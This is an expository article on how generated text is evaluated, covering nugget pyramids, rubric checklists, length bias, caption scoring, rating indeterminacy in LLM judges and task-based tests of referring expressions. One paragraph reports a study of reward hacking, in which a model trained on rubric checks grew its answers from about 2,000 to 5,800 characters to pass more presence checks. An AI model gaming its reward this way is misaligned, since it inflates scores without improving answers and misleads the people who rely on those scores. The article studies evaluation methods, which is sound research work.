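Dividing nuggets into two classes causes a bigger problem. The only vital nugget about the F-16 fighter was that the first ones were built in 1974, so any answer without that fact scored zero, whatever else it contained. For 41 of the 64 questions in 2004, at least half of the answers scored zero.

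Lin and Demner-Fushman's solution was to build pyramids from nuggets. They asked nine more people to label every nugget, then weighted each nugget by the number of people who called it vital. Any nugget that at least one person considered vital could contribute to recall. Program rankings based on these weights had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.94 with the rankings from each person's own labels, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 for rankings based on the original assessor's labels. Some of this improvement is automatic, because each person's labels also went into the pyramid. Adding labels from more than two people brought no further statistically significant gain. TREC adopted the method on a large scale in 2006. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Dang and Lin found that combining several assessors' judgments made the evaluation more stable.

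These weights are counts of opinions about importance, whereas Nenkova and Passonneau counted mentions. An assessor can call a fact vital without having to fit it into a summary, which removes the bias towards facts that take few words to state. But assessors don't have to give up one fact to include another, so they can call almost everything vital.

Language models now do much of this work. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), lists written entirely by a model had around 18 nuggets per topic, compared with around 14 when people wrote or edited them, and people labelled fewer nuggets vital. One of TREC's current tasks is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. *CoverageBench* (2026) notes that such an answer can lack a nugget because the search never found it, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the program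 chose badly among the facts it had.

According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), a model also decides whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. It measures *content coverage*, the share of a list of facts that a text mentions, and no longer includes an allowance for length. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz recommends that models do the matching but people decide which nuggets matter. Experts who only review a model's suggestions tend to approve them without much thought.

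### Checklists with alternatives

A list of nuggets can't represent a rule that any two facts out of seven are enough. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names a few, and two answers with no dish in common can be equally good. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GAMUT, a test from Meta with 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses.

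Each question has a *rubric*, a written standard for marking the answers. Its items can take five forms:

- a single fact
- a strict list, in which every entry is necessary
- a flexible list, in which a certain number of entries is enough
- a process, whose steps must be in the right order
- a relationship between two things.

Each item is also classed as answer-critical, valuable or context. Fixed rules then turn the rubric into a flat list of checks, because model judges are more consistent when they assess one narrow point at a time. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer-critical list of seven dishes becomes one answer-critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven valuable checks, one for each dish. An answer that names any two of the dishes meets the main requirement, and naming more earns extra credit.

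For each check, the judge decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of these verdicts, the score for each level of importance is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

A contradiction therefore lowers the score more than an omission does. The total weights the answer-critical score at 0.6, the valuable score at 0.3 and the context score at 0.1. If a level has no checks, the others share its weight.

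We can apply these rules to the photograph of the woman. Suppose the rubric contains only a flexible list that requires at least one of "black shirt" and "red skirt". This produces one answer-critical check and two valuable ones. If the two levels share the spare weight in proportion, and the judge decides that "red shirt" contradicts both checks that involve the shirt, the results are:

| Description | Answer-critical | Valuable | Total |
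|---|---|---|---|
| Black shirt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Red skirt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Red shirt | −1 | −0.67 | −0.89 |

The two true descriptions now tie, and the false one comes last. Word matching against the black-shirt reference had put the false one first.

The rubric can do this only if its author thought of both garments. Naming an eighth dish does not change the score, even if the dish does use the ingredient. Missing alternatives are therefore still a problem, but a much smaller one than with whole reference texts, because there are far fewer relevant facts than ways to word them.

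The rubrics for 86% of GAMUT's questions include flexible lists, and 98% of the rubrics contain something other than single facts. Chen and colleagues conclude that a list of separately required facts would misrepresent nearly all the questions. But the percentages are high partly because the model that drafted the rubrics was instructed to use these structures.

The highest score among the 14 models tested was 58.7%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same model had drafted the questions and rubrics, which people then revised, and it also judged the answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers instead, the ranking stayed the same and no score changed by more than 1.8 points. Gemini evidently didn't favour itself as a judge, but this test can't show whether the rubrics favour the facts that Gemini tends to mention. Rubrics drafted by a different model would help settle that.

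Detailed criteria may add little when a question has an official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model judges marked answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The study measured reliability as how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than the judges, on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. For 12 of the questions, reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges saw only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628. GAMUT's questions, by contrast, often have no complete answer that could replace a rubric.

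### Longer answers cover more

A score that counts the facts in a text encourages longer texts unless something limits their length. The original pyramid score limits length by comparing a summary with the best one of the same size, and the early nugget score used a character allowance. Content coverage alone does not limit length.

In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) calculated the correlation between report length and coverage within each topic. They used the seven programs they entered in the competition, which wrote reports of up to 1,024 words. The correlation averaged 0.42 on 17 topics with rubrics written by people, and 0.72 on 25 topics with automatically generated nuggets. A longer automatic list may simply give a long report more chances to match something.

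But the two figures come from different topics, so automation alone may not explain the increase. Comparing automatic and human lists for the same topics would be a better test.

Zendel and colleagues stress that length was also tied to the design of the programs. The program with the shortest reports, averaging 389 words, had the lowest coverage, but it also used weaker models than the leading programs and might have done badly at any length. Another program averaged 754 words but covered fewer of the automatic nuggets than one that averaged 613. Isolating the effect of length would require running the same program with several word limits.

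Readers didn't always prefer the reports with higher coverage. On 13 of the first 17 topics, assessors comparing reports from two of the team's programs preferred the program with lower coverage. Its reports were also shorter, averaging 805 words against 951, but Zendel and colleagues found no link between the difference in length and the strength of the preference on individual topics, so brevity may not be the reason. On the other 25 topics, assessors had to write their own nuggets before comparing the reports, and they favored the program with higher coverage, though the result wasn't statistically significant. Because the topics were also different, the change in procedure may not explain the reversal.

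The link between length and score is more worrying when developers train a model to satisfy a checklist. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers tended to pass more of the checks that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with checks that required something to be absent. The paper points out that each added claim could be wrong. It doesn't establish that the checks caused the growth, which would require comparing the model with one trained the same way on different checks.

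A correlation between length and score doesn't mean that judges reward length for its own sake. In Lin's examination study, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, but models that generally wrote longer answers didn't get higher scores than the others. An answer that leaves out part of what the question asks for will usually be both shorter and worse, which is enough to produce a correlation. The rubrics had at most four criteria, so a writer who had met them all could gain nothing by continuing, whereas an open-ended list would leave much more to gain.

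### Leaving mood out of the score

Some statements in a description are hard to put on any checklist. One person may find a photographed street peaceful and another gloomy, and the photograph doesn't prove either wrong. Evaluators can avoid such disagreements by excluding mood and interpretation, as *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did when comparing its own model's captions with those of four other models.

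For each of 500 images, a judge model compared the five captions and listed facts that each one omitted or got wrong. Human annotators then checked these claims. They had to judge only objective facts, such as objects, colours, numbers and positions, and mark any claim about atmosphere, aesthetics, the photographer's intentions or the story behind a scene as undecidable, with the note "subjective".

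VCap's captions had the fewest confirmed omissions, but they were also by far the longest:

| Model | Average words | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 4,289 | 442 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 |

Seed 2.0 Pro used a third as many words as VCap but had only 4% more omissions. VCap's extra thousand words per caption therefore seem to have added few facts that this procedure could detect.

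An example that Lu and colleagues print in full suggests what some of the words were used for. The photograph shows a flowering tree, a beige building, a parked truck and three people on a pavement. After two rounds of training, VCap's caption describes the perspective as "slightly voyeuristic" and the atmosphere as "slightly melancholic". It ends with a section on narrative and mood, in which the scene suggests "themes of fleeting moments". The model's caption from before training already had a sentence of this kind, but the later caption has far more of them.

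The annotators' instructions excluded all of this from the counts, so a remark about the mood couldn't affect a caption's result, whether it was fitting or unfounded. The counts also excluded the reader's time, although someone using a screen reader would have to listen to the whole text. The reward used in training included a score for text quality, which covered conciseness, but that score made up only a tenth of the total.

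Lu and colleagues also apply the exclusion inconsistently. When they discuss the example, they list "lighting mood" among the details that make the later captions more complete, and they say that the last caption adds atmospheric content without new false statements. But their rules for human annotation exclude atmosphere from judgments of both completeness and truth.

Excluding mood is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether a model recognises objects, but harder to justify if the aim is to measure a caption's overall quality, because some readers want this information. Blind and low-vision readers wanted to know about facial expressions in every scenario that Stangl and colleagues studied, and "she looks relieved" goes only slightly further than "she is smiling". If the woman in the photograph has just been elected mayor, a news caption may have more reason to mention her relief than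 her skirt.

A pyramid could include descriptions of mood without anyone deciding whether they are true. If four out of five people describe a street as quiet, "quiet" gets a weight of 4, and "melancholic" gets 0 if nobody mentions it. The weights would measure how many people share an impression, which matters more for mood than for the colour of a shirt. Researchers who prefer to exclude mood could report what proportion of each caption they left unscored.

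## How can raters and model judges be checked when several ratings are reasonable?

The annotators who checked VCap's captions could mark a remark about mood as undecidable. Most raters must give one verdict even when they could defend more than one. For example, "A woman is standing in front of a building" is true of the photograph of the woman in the black shirt and red skirt, but it leaves out everything she is wearing. One rater may call it a good description because it contains no mistake, another may disagree because it fits thousands of other photographs, and a third may find both answers reasonable. Raters can work without a reference description, but several ratings of the same text may then be reasonable.

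Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where several ratings are reasonable. It complicates replacing human raters with a model judge, because researchers first have to check the judge against people.

### Counting matches with a gold label

The usual check has four steps:

1. Several people rate each text in a sample.
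2. The researchers reduce the ratings of each text to a gold label, often by majority vote.
3. The model judge rates the same texts.
4. The researchers count how often its ratings match the gold labels.

If a model judge matches human ratings often enough, researchers let it rate new texts alone. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*. They object to relying on the match rate this way because it doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

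A judge can have a high agreement rate and still be nearly useless for its purpose. BLiMP, a grammar test for language models, consists of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be acceptable and the other not. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), about 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, in that human judges didn't support the official answer. A program that approved every pair without reading it would therefore match the human verdicts about 94.5% of the time. A panel of three models, which had to choose one sentence from each pair, matched them 94.9% of the time but found only 11% of the faulty pairs. A panel of five people matched the verdicts of other human judges 93.4% of the time and found 44% of the faulty pairs.

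The direction of the mismatches also matters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to legal questions, a model judge and human raters gave the same verdict on 88.3% of answers. On 10.8% the judge rejected an answer that people had accepted, and on only 0.9% it accepted one that people had rejected, so it was stricter than they were. These figures give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.74. Two human raters, who had an official answer and the relevant documents for each question, reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so the human standard was solid here.

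A gold label is less reliable when raters disagree for good reasons. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares marks for essays from the Thai bar examination. Three examiners gave one essay 1, 7 and 8, while three model judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. If the gold label is the average of the examiners' marks, 5.3, the models look very accurate, even though no examiner gave a mark near that. If it is the median, 7, all three models' marks are too low.

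### Forced choices and response sets

Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, where the rater must pick exactly one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a *response set*, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. If the options are yes and no, the possible response sets are only yes, only no, and both.

An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), traces the ratings that researchers see back to three causes. People interpret the task or the text differently. They make errors, for instance when their attention lapses. And when they find several options reasonable, the format makes them drop all but one. In symbols,

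O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of raters who would give each response set after careful thought, and E contains the probabilities that a rater reports a different set by mistake. F contains the probabilities of picking each option from each set, and O is the resulting share of forced choices that go to each option.

Suppose that 30% of raters accept only yes for the vague description of the woman, 30% accept only no, and 40% accept both. Nobody makes a mistake. The gold label then depends on what the last group does when it has to choose:

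| How often people who accept both pick yes | Yes | No | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 30% + 10% = 40% | 60% | No |
| Three quarters of the time | 30% + 30% = 60% | 40% | Yes |

The majority answer flips even though no rater has changed their view of the description. Something as small as a habit of giving the writer the benefit of the doubt could change which answer the undecided raters choose. The response sets would be the same in both rows, with 70% of raters accepting "yes" and 70% accepting "no".

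Errors can produce the same effect. Suppose half the people who accept both answers overlook the case for yes and report only no, while the other half pick yes three quarters of the time. The reported sets are now 30% only yes, 50% only no and 20% both, so yes gets 30% + 15% = 45% of the forced choices. Yes would also get 45% in a careful group where people who accept both pick it three times in eight, so nobody could distinguish the two groups by their forced choices alone.

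The same forced-choice result can come from many different combinations of rater opinions. A 50–50 split could mean that half the raters accept only "yes" and half accept only "no". It could also mean that every rater accepts both answers and picks one at random, in which case they agree completely.

### How the check selects the wrong judge

A model judge that accepts both yes and no must also pick one, and it may pick differently from people. Suppose people who accept both pick yes a quarter of the time, so the gold label for the vague description is no. Over repeated runs, Judge A accepts only yes, only no, or both as often as the human raters do, but when it accepts both, it picks yes three quarters of the time. Its usual answer is therefore yes, which the check marks wrong. The check marks Judge B right, even though it always answers no and never accepts yes.

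Guerdan and colleagues compare response sets instead. For each option, they take the share of people who accept it, subtract the share of the judge's runs that accept it, square the difference and add up the squares. Lower is better:

Judge A: (0.7 − 0.7)² + (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0

Judge B: (0.7 − 0)² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.58

A judge can't do well on this measure just by accepting everything. If all the human raters accepted only "yes", a judge that accepted both options would score (1 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² = 1.

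Guerdan and colleagues selected judges using various measures of agreement, then tested them on practical tasks, including deciding which texts to suppress and estimating what share of texts had a property such as toxicity. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using the usual forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

The earlier version, with eight models, gives more detail. The tasks included rating texts for relevance, fluency, coherence and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times in each format, which let the researchers estimate β, the probability that a rater who picks the unfavourable option would also have accepted the favourable one. With β, one can work back from forced choices to acceptance:

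share accepting yes = share picking yes + β × share picking no

In the first row of the table above, 60% of raters pick no, and half of them (30% of all raters) accept both answers. β is therefore 0.5, and the formula gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. In the second row, β is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The formula recovers the same opinion in both rows, even though most raters pick no in the first and yes in the second.

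Models differed widely in β, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure of that task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error of the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models are long outdated, but a more capable judge would still have to pick one option when it finds two reasonable.

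A weakness of the experiments is that Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. They used values of β from the range they had found in the models. Their results therefore show what happens if people settle ties differently from a judge, but not how often people do.

Collecting real response sets for a whole dataset takes extra work, since raters have to consider every option. The researchers found that 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate β, and that judges selected with the estimate were almost as good as those selected with complete response sets. But this method uses one β for a whole task. People who say no to a vague description may often accept yes as well, whereas people who say no to "A woman in a red shirt" because it's false presumably wouldn't. Using the same β for both would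 make false descriptions seem more acceptable than they are.

### Judges that have no reference

All this assumes that a judge's ratings are stable, and often they aren't. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 model judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated every answer ten times, with the usual randomness in its output. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports the same kind of inconsistency across several text-generation tasks.

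The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale. Every prompt came with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a five-point scale, a large Llama model scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1%.

Girrbach and colleagues treat ties as a failure to discriminate. Many ties probably are, but a tie is also the right result for two equally good texts, such as the black-shirt and red-skirt sentences. They used another model's choice between two answers as the standard, and like any forced choice, it doesn't allow a tie.

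Their remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score before it writes one down:

S = sum over all scores i of i × p(i)

If a judge gives one description a 60% chance of a 7, 35% of an 8 and 5% of a 9, its probability-weighted average score is 7.45. If the chances for another description are 45%, 40% and 15%, the average is 7.7, even though the most likely score is still 7. These averages don't change from run to run. Scores computed from a model's internal probabilities identified the preferred answer up to five percentage points more often on average than scores the model writes out. But a single decimal number can't show whether the judge considers both 7 and 8 reasonable or is unsure which to choose. Finding out requires asking for a response set, which lists every rating the judge considers reasonable.

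Using several judges doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other on scores much more than three human annotators did, and the paper concludes that the models followed a common model pattern rather than human judgment. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 mistakes that a judge called Jev Noul made on HealthBench, a medical test. Three other language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if they erred independently. A jury of the three never beat the most accurate single judge, although the researchers picked that judge after seeing the results, which favours it.

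Model judges also tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer to compare them with. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this tendency in three languages. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human judgments on the subset of answers that people annotated.

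Giving a judge a reference works only when the reference settles what is correct. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the material that judges were given. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. On news summaries, judges raised fewer false alarms when they could read the original article, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of this gain in precision. With only the reference summary, judges were slightly worse at telling faulty summaries from sound ones than they were with neither the summary nor the article. The judges may have treated every departure from the reference as a fault, which would explain these results, but the figures don't prove it.

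Judges usually needed to see the source. In one example, an assistant told a user that its documents didn't give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The judge found no error in three attempts when it saw only this answer. When it could also read the documents, it identified one that gave a range of prices per square foot.

References can also be incomplete when the question has a factual answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 correct answers that didn't match any listed reference. These answers received average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 from judges that saw only the references, and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that saw facts from Wikipedia.

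Like Guerdan and colleagues, who studied the choice of judge, Feng and colleagues found that such gaps can change a decision. They compared rules for converting a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is correct. The selected rules looked better than the model's raw confidence when only exact matches with a reference counted as correct, but they were worse when people marked the same 141 answers. A repeat with new questions found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

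### Disagreement as information

If several ratings can be reasonable, researchers who keep only the majority's rating discard information they might want, as the computational linguist Barbara Plank argued in 2022. She calls cases in which different labels are all plausible *human label variation*, because "disagreement" suggests that somebody must be wrong. On this view, a 60–40 split between yes and no is a finding about the text and its readers, and recording only "yes" as the gold label misreports that finding.

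Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, add that it matters why ratings vary. They call an input ambiguous if it lacks information that a rater needs, which Harvey and colleagues call impossibility. They call it *polyphonic* if its meaning is clear but people can hold different valid views of it. For example, everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. If a photograph ends at the woman's waist, "skirt" is ambiguous because raters can't see whether she is wearing one. Whether a description that mentions no clothes is good enough is a polyphonic question.

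They propose seven criteria for models that deal with such material. A model should:

1. recognise when an input allows several judgments
2. recognise whether the cause is ambiguity, polyphony or both
3. identify what in the input gives rise to it
4. predict people's judgments accurately
5. match how common each opinion is
6. represent minority views as well as dominant ones
7. present all this without overwhelming the user.

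A model judge that answers no to the vague description may match the gold label perfectly and still fail nearly all of these. To meet the fifth, it would have to report something like the true split of opinion. That split would have to come from response sets, because otherwise the judge would learn to reproduce how people usually break ties.

Khurana and colleagues checked 64 papers against their list. Most tested the fourth criterion. Only one explicitly tested whether a model could tell why an input was open to interpretation, and none tested the second or the last. The survey wasn't exhaustive, and only one author classified each paper, after practising on a shared sample, so some classifications may be open to dispute.

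### What clearer instructions can settle

Others would say that much of this variation comes from badly designed tasks. Khurana and colleagues themselves list vague guidelines as one of three sources of disagreement, alongside the input and the annotator. For example, if the guidelines don't say how to label a city's name when it stands for a government, some annotators will label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a place and others as an organisation. A rule for such cases would end the disagreement without suppressing anyone's perspective.

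The law essay that received marks of 1, 7 and 8 looks like a similar case. The examiner who gave it 1 wrote that it omitted Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. The examiner who gave it 7 found the section implicit in the reasoning. Both noticed that the essay did not name the section, and a rule on whether candidates must name it would probably bring their marks much closer together.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend making tasks clearer where possible. They suggest adding the option "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. In the example of the vague description, 30% would then choose yes, 30% no and 40% maybe. The result would no longer depend on how raters break ties. The "maybe" option records raters' uncertainty, while a rule that descriptions must mention clothing would remove it.

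Breaking a broad question into narrow ones, as a rubric does, may also help. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people said which of two answers they preferred overall, then compared the answers on particular attributes. Agreement fell as low as 0.40 for some overall preferences, but never below 0.58 for attributes. The people who disagreed may therefore have seen similar strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. However, the study used only 23 pairs of answers, nearly all chosen because models disagreed about them. Stating an overall preference first may also have influenced the attribute comparisons.

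Other results suggest that instructions have limits. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), human raters and a model judge scored three kinds of work using the same written criteria. For generated images, which raters could compare with a target picture, the judge's scores correlated at 0.575 with the average human score. For invented acronyms, which raters scored partly on how funny they found them, the correlation was 0.156. More detailed criteria are unlikely to remove differences in what raters find funny.

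Trained raters can still disagree. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), eight trained raters worked in pairs on the same documents and reached a weighted kappa of only 0.21, on a scale that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Low agreement alone doesn't show why the raters differed. The model judge scored higher than people on both tasks, averaging 13.8 and 17.3 where people averaged 9.6 and 11.8.

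These comparisons also involve different tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of instructions. A direct test would randomly split raters into two groups and have both rate the same descriptions. One group would be asked only whether each description is good. The other would learn who the reader is, what the reader wants to do, and how to treat omissions. Everyone would give response sets and rate some descriptions again a few weeks later.

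If raters disagree because the instructions are vague, those given detailed instructions should accept both answers less often and settle on the same one. If they disagree because their opinions differ, each rater should give a definite answer and repeat it weeks later, while the group stays divided. Raters who change their answers without ever having accepted both are probably being careless, or they may have changed their minds.

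Response sets would also show how many raters' judgments a new rule overrides. Suppose the researchers decide a description without clothing is not good enough. The rule contradicts the 30% of the original raters who accepted only "yes". Another 40% accepted both "yes" and "no", so for them the rule only chooses between two answers they already considered reasonable. Under forced choice, between 40% and 60% of raters would have appeared to disagree with the rule, depending on which answer those who accepted both happened to choose.

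## Does a text that resembles human writing serve its user better?

Researchers can test a description by giving it to someone who needs it and measuring whether it helps, rather than asking raters what they think of it. They don't have to decide which valid text is the right one, because two different descriptions can work equally well. They can also test an assumption behind reference-based metrics, that a text is better the more it resembles one a person wrote.

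### Picking out one object among seven

In *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, Belz and Gatt (2008) tested this assumption on 15 programs. Each program received data about seven pieces of furniture or seven people and chose which attributes to mention so that a reader could tell one of them, the target, from the other six. In an example from a companion paper by Gatt and Belz, *Attribute Selection for Referring Expression Generation*, the target is a small blue fan facing left, which a person had described as "the blue fan facing left".

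A simple converter turned every program's choices into words and always used the same words for the same attribute. The descriptions therefore differed only in which attributes they included.

Belz and Gatt measured likeness to human descriptions in several ways. The *Dice coefficient* compares the two sets of attributes directly:

Dice = 2 × attributes in both sets ÷ (attributes in the program's set + attributes in the person's set)

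A program that chose "small blue fan" would match two of the person's three attributes, so its Dice score would be 4/6, or 0.67. But if the display contains only one small blue fan, this description identifies the target just as well. Belz and Gatt also used BLEU, ROUGE, edit distance and NIST, a version of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences.

They then ran two experiments, each with 30 participants and 2,250 trials, in which people clicked on the picture they thought a description referred to. In the first experiment, the description and the pictures appeared together. In the second, participants read the description and then called up the pictures, which gave separate figures for reading time, identification time and errors.

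The likeness measures mostly agreed with each other. BLEU and Dice, for example, had a correlation of 0.89 across the 15 programs, but BLEU's correlation with identification time was only 0.04. The only significant correlation between likeness and performance was between NIST and reading time (0.54), and it was unfavorable, since people took longer to read the output of programs with better NIST scores.

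Four of the programs illustrate the lack of a pattern:

| Program | Dice | BLEU | Reading time | Identification time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-FBN | 0.77 | 0.52 | 1.84 s | 2.19 s | 6.0% |
| DIT-DS | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.30 s | 1.86 s | 2.0% |
| TITCH-AS | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.23 s | 1.77 s | 4.7% |
| IS-FBS | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1.46 s | 2.18 s | 7.3% |

IS-FBN produced the most human-like descriptions, but its readers were the slowest to find the target. DIT-DS's descriptions were almost as human-like, and its readers were much faster and made a third as many errors. IS-FBS produced the least human-like descriptions, and its readers took about as long as IS-FBN's.

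IS-FBS was also the only program that always chose the smallest set of attributes that singled out the target. Readers tended to take longer to identify the target when a program did this more often (a correlation of 0.56). No other program did it more than about 20% of the time, however, so the result depends heavily on IS-FBS. Gatt and Belz suggest that the shortest descriptions often leave out the type of object, such as "fan", because it seldom helps to distinguish the target. People usually name the type anyway, and this may help readers, even though overall likeness to human descriptions did not predict performance.

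### How much 15 programs can show

The lack of a significant correlation doesn't prove that likeness and usefulness are unrelated. With 15 programs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant. By the usual approximation, the true correlation between BLEU and identification time could plausibly be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.54, so human-like descriptions could have a moderately strong tendency to work better, or worse.

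The NIST result is also weak evidence. Belz and Gatt tested 24 correlations between eight likeness measures and three performance measures. Even if none of these relationships were real, about one would still pass the 5% threshold by chance, on average.

Errors were too rare to be informative. Each program's descriptions appeared in 150 trials in the second experiment, and readers made between two and 11 errors per program. The programs didn't differ significantly on this measure, and their error rates in the two experiments didn't correlate either. Times were more consistent across the two experiments, partly because IS-FBN had the slowest readers both times among the 14 programs that stayed the same. (Belz and Gatt left IS-FBS out of this comparison because the first experiment had used a faulty version of it.)

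The task was easy and narrow. Every description singled out its target, so the experiments compared texts that were all good enough in principle. Likeness to a human text might predict usefulness better if some descriptions were false or ambiguous, as most of van Miltenburg and Elliott's were. The results still give a reason to test whether likeness predicts usefulness before relying on a likeness score, as Belz and Gatt conclude.

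### How useful are the human descriptions?

If resembling human writing makes a text useful, descriptions written by people should do well. *The TUNA-REG Challenge 2009* (Gatt, Belz and Kow, 2009) compared two sets of human-written descriptions with the output of six programs. This time the programs also generated the wording. Sixteen participants each looked at the pictures while a synthetic voice read a share of the descriptions, then clicked on the target.

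| Source | BLEU | Correct target | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPH | 0.47 | 96% | 3.07 s |
| USP-EACH | 0.27 | 90% | 3.07 s |
| IS-FP-GT | 0.28 | 68% | 3.17 s |
| First human set | 0.12 | 91% | 3.52 s |
| Second human set | 0.12 | 83% | 3.46 s |

The human descriptions had the lowest BLEU scores, partly because the researchers scored each human set against only the other, but scored the programs against two references. People also varied a great deal. Two people typed exactly the same description of a target in only three of the 112 cases.

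Listeners also took significantly longer with the human descriptions than with those from GRAPH and USP-EACH. The human descriptions came from an unsupervised online experiment, and the participants may not have tried very hard. Belz and Reiter (2006), quoted in a University of Edinburgh lecture, reported a similar finding for professional writing, where experts in a field sometimes preferred generated texts to those written by other experts. A human text is therefore not necessarily the best a program can aim for.

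A program can imitate human writing closely and still serve its users poorly. IS-FP-GT's developers designed it to copy the style of individual writers, using each writer's earlier descriptions where these were available. It came second among the programs on both BLEU and edit distance, but its listeners found the right target least often, and only 46% of the time for furniture. But the two qualities can occur together, since GRAPH had the most human-like descriptions and the most accurate listeners.

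Human ratings predicted performance much better than BLEU did. One of eight native speakers rated each description. The raters knew which picture was the target and judged how easily someone who didn't know could find it. Across the six programs, these ratings correlated at 0.95 with the share of correct clicks, compared with 0.49 for BLEU. Separate fluency ratings were strongly linked with faster identification.

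Six programs are even fewer than 15, so the true relationship could easily be strong despite BLEU's measured correlation of 0.49. Still, it makes sense that the ratings succeeded. The raters knew what the description was for and were asked to predict the outcome of the task, so they could give a high rating to any description that would work, whether or not it resembled somebody else's.

### Adding small tasks to ratings

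Ratings of general quality alone can miss differences between texts. In an earlier study, participants rated the clarity, grammar and coherence of short passages in which programs had chosen how to refer to people, places and organisations. The raters could hardly distinguish the programs' choices from each other or from the human originals. In *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024) repeated the study and added two small tasks.

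One passage introduces AWH Engineering College and then says that "the school" has 250 employees. Participants answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether "the school" refers to the college. They also rated the passage and rewrote any expression they thought they could improve. Eight people completed these tasks for each of 240 passages, and 128 people took part in all.

This time, participants rated the human passages significantly higher than those of every program on all three qualities. But the program with the most successful references was a simple rule-based one:

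| | Rule-based program | Human originals |
|---|---|---|
| References that identified their subject | 99.4% | 94.6% |
| Average clarity, out of 7 | 4.78 | 5.17 |
| Average grammar, out of 7 | 4.12 | 4.85 |
| Average coherence, out of 7 | 4.62 | 5.10 |
| Expressions that participants rewrote | 28% | 20% |

The program nearly always repeated the full name and otherwise used a pronoun. Readers knew who or what the text referred to but enjoyed it less than human writing. Human writers used more varied expressions, which read better but were occasionally unclear. Which text serves its user better depends on whether the user is looking up a fact or reading the whole page.

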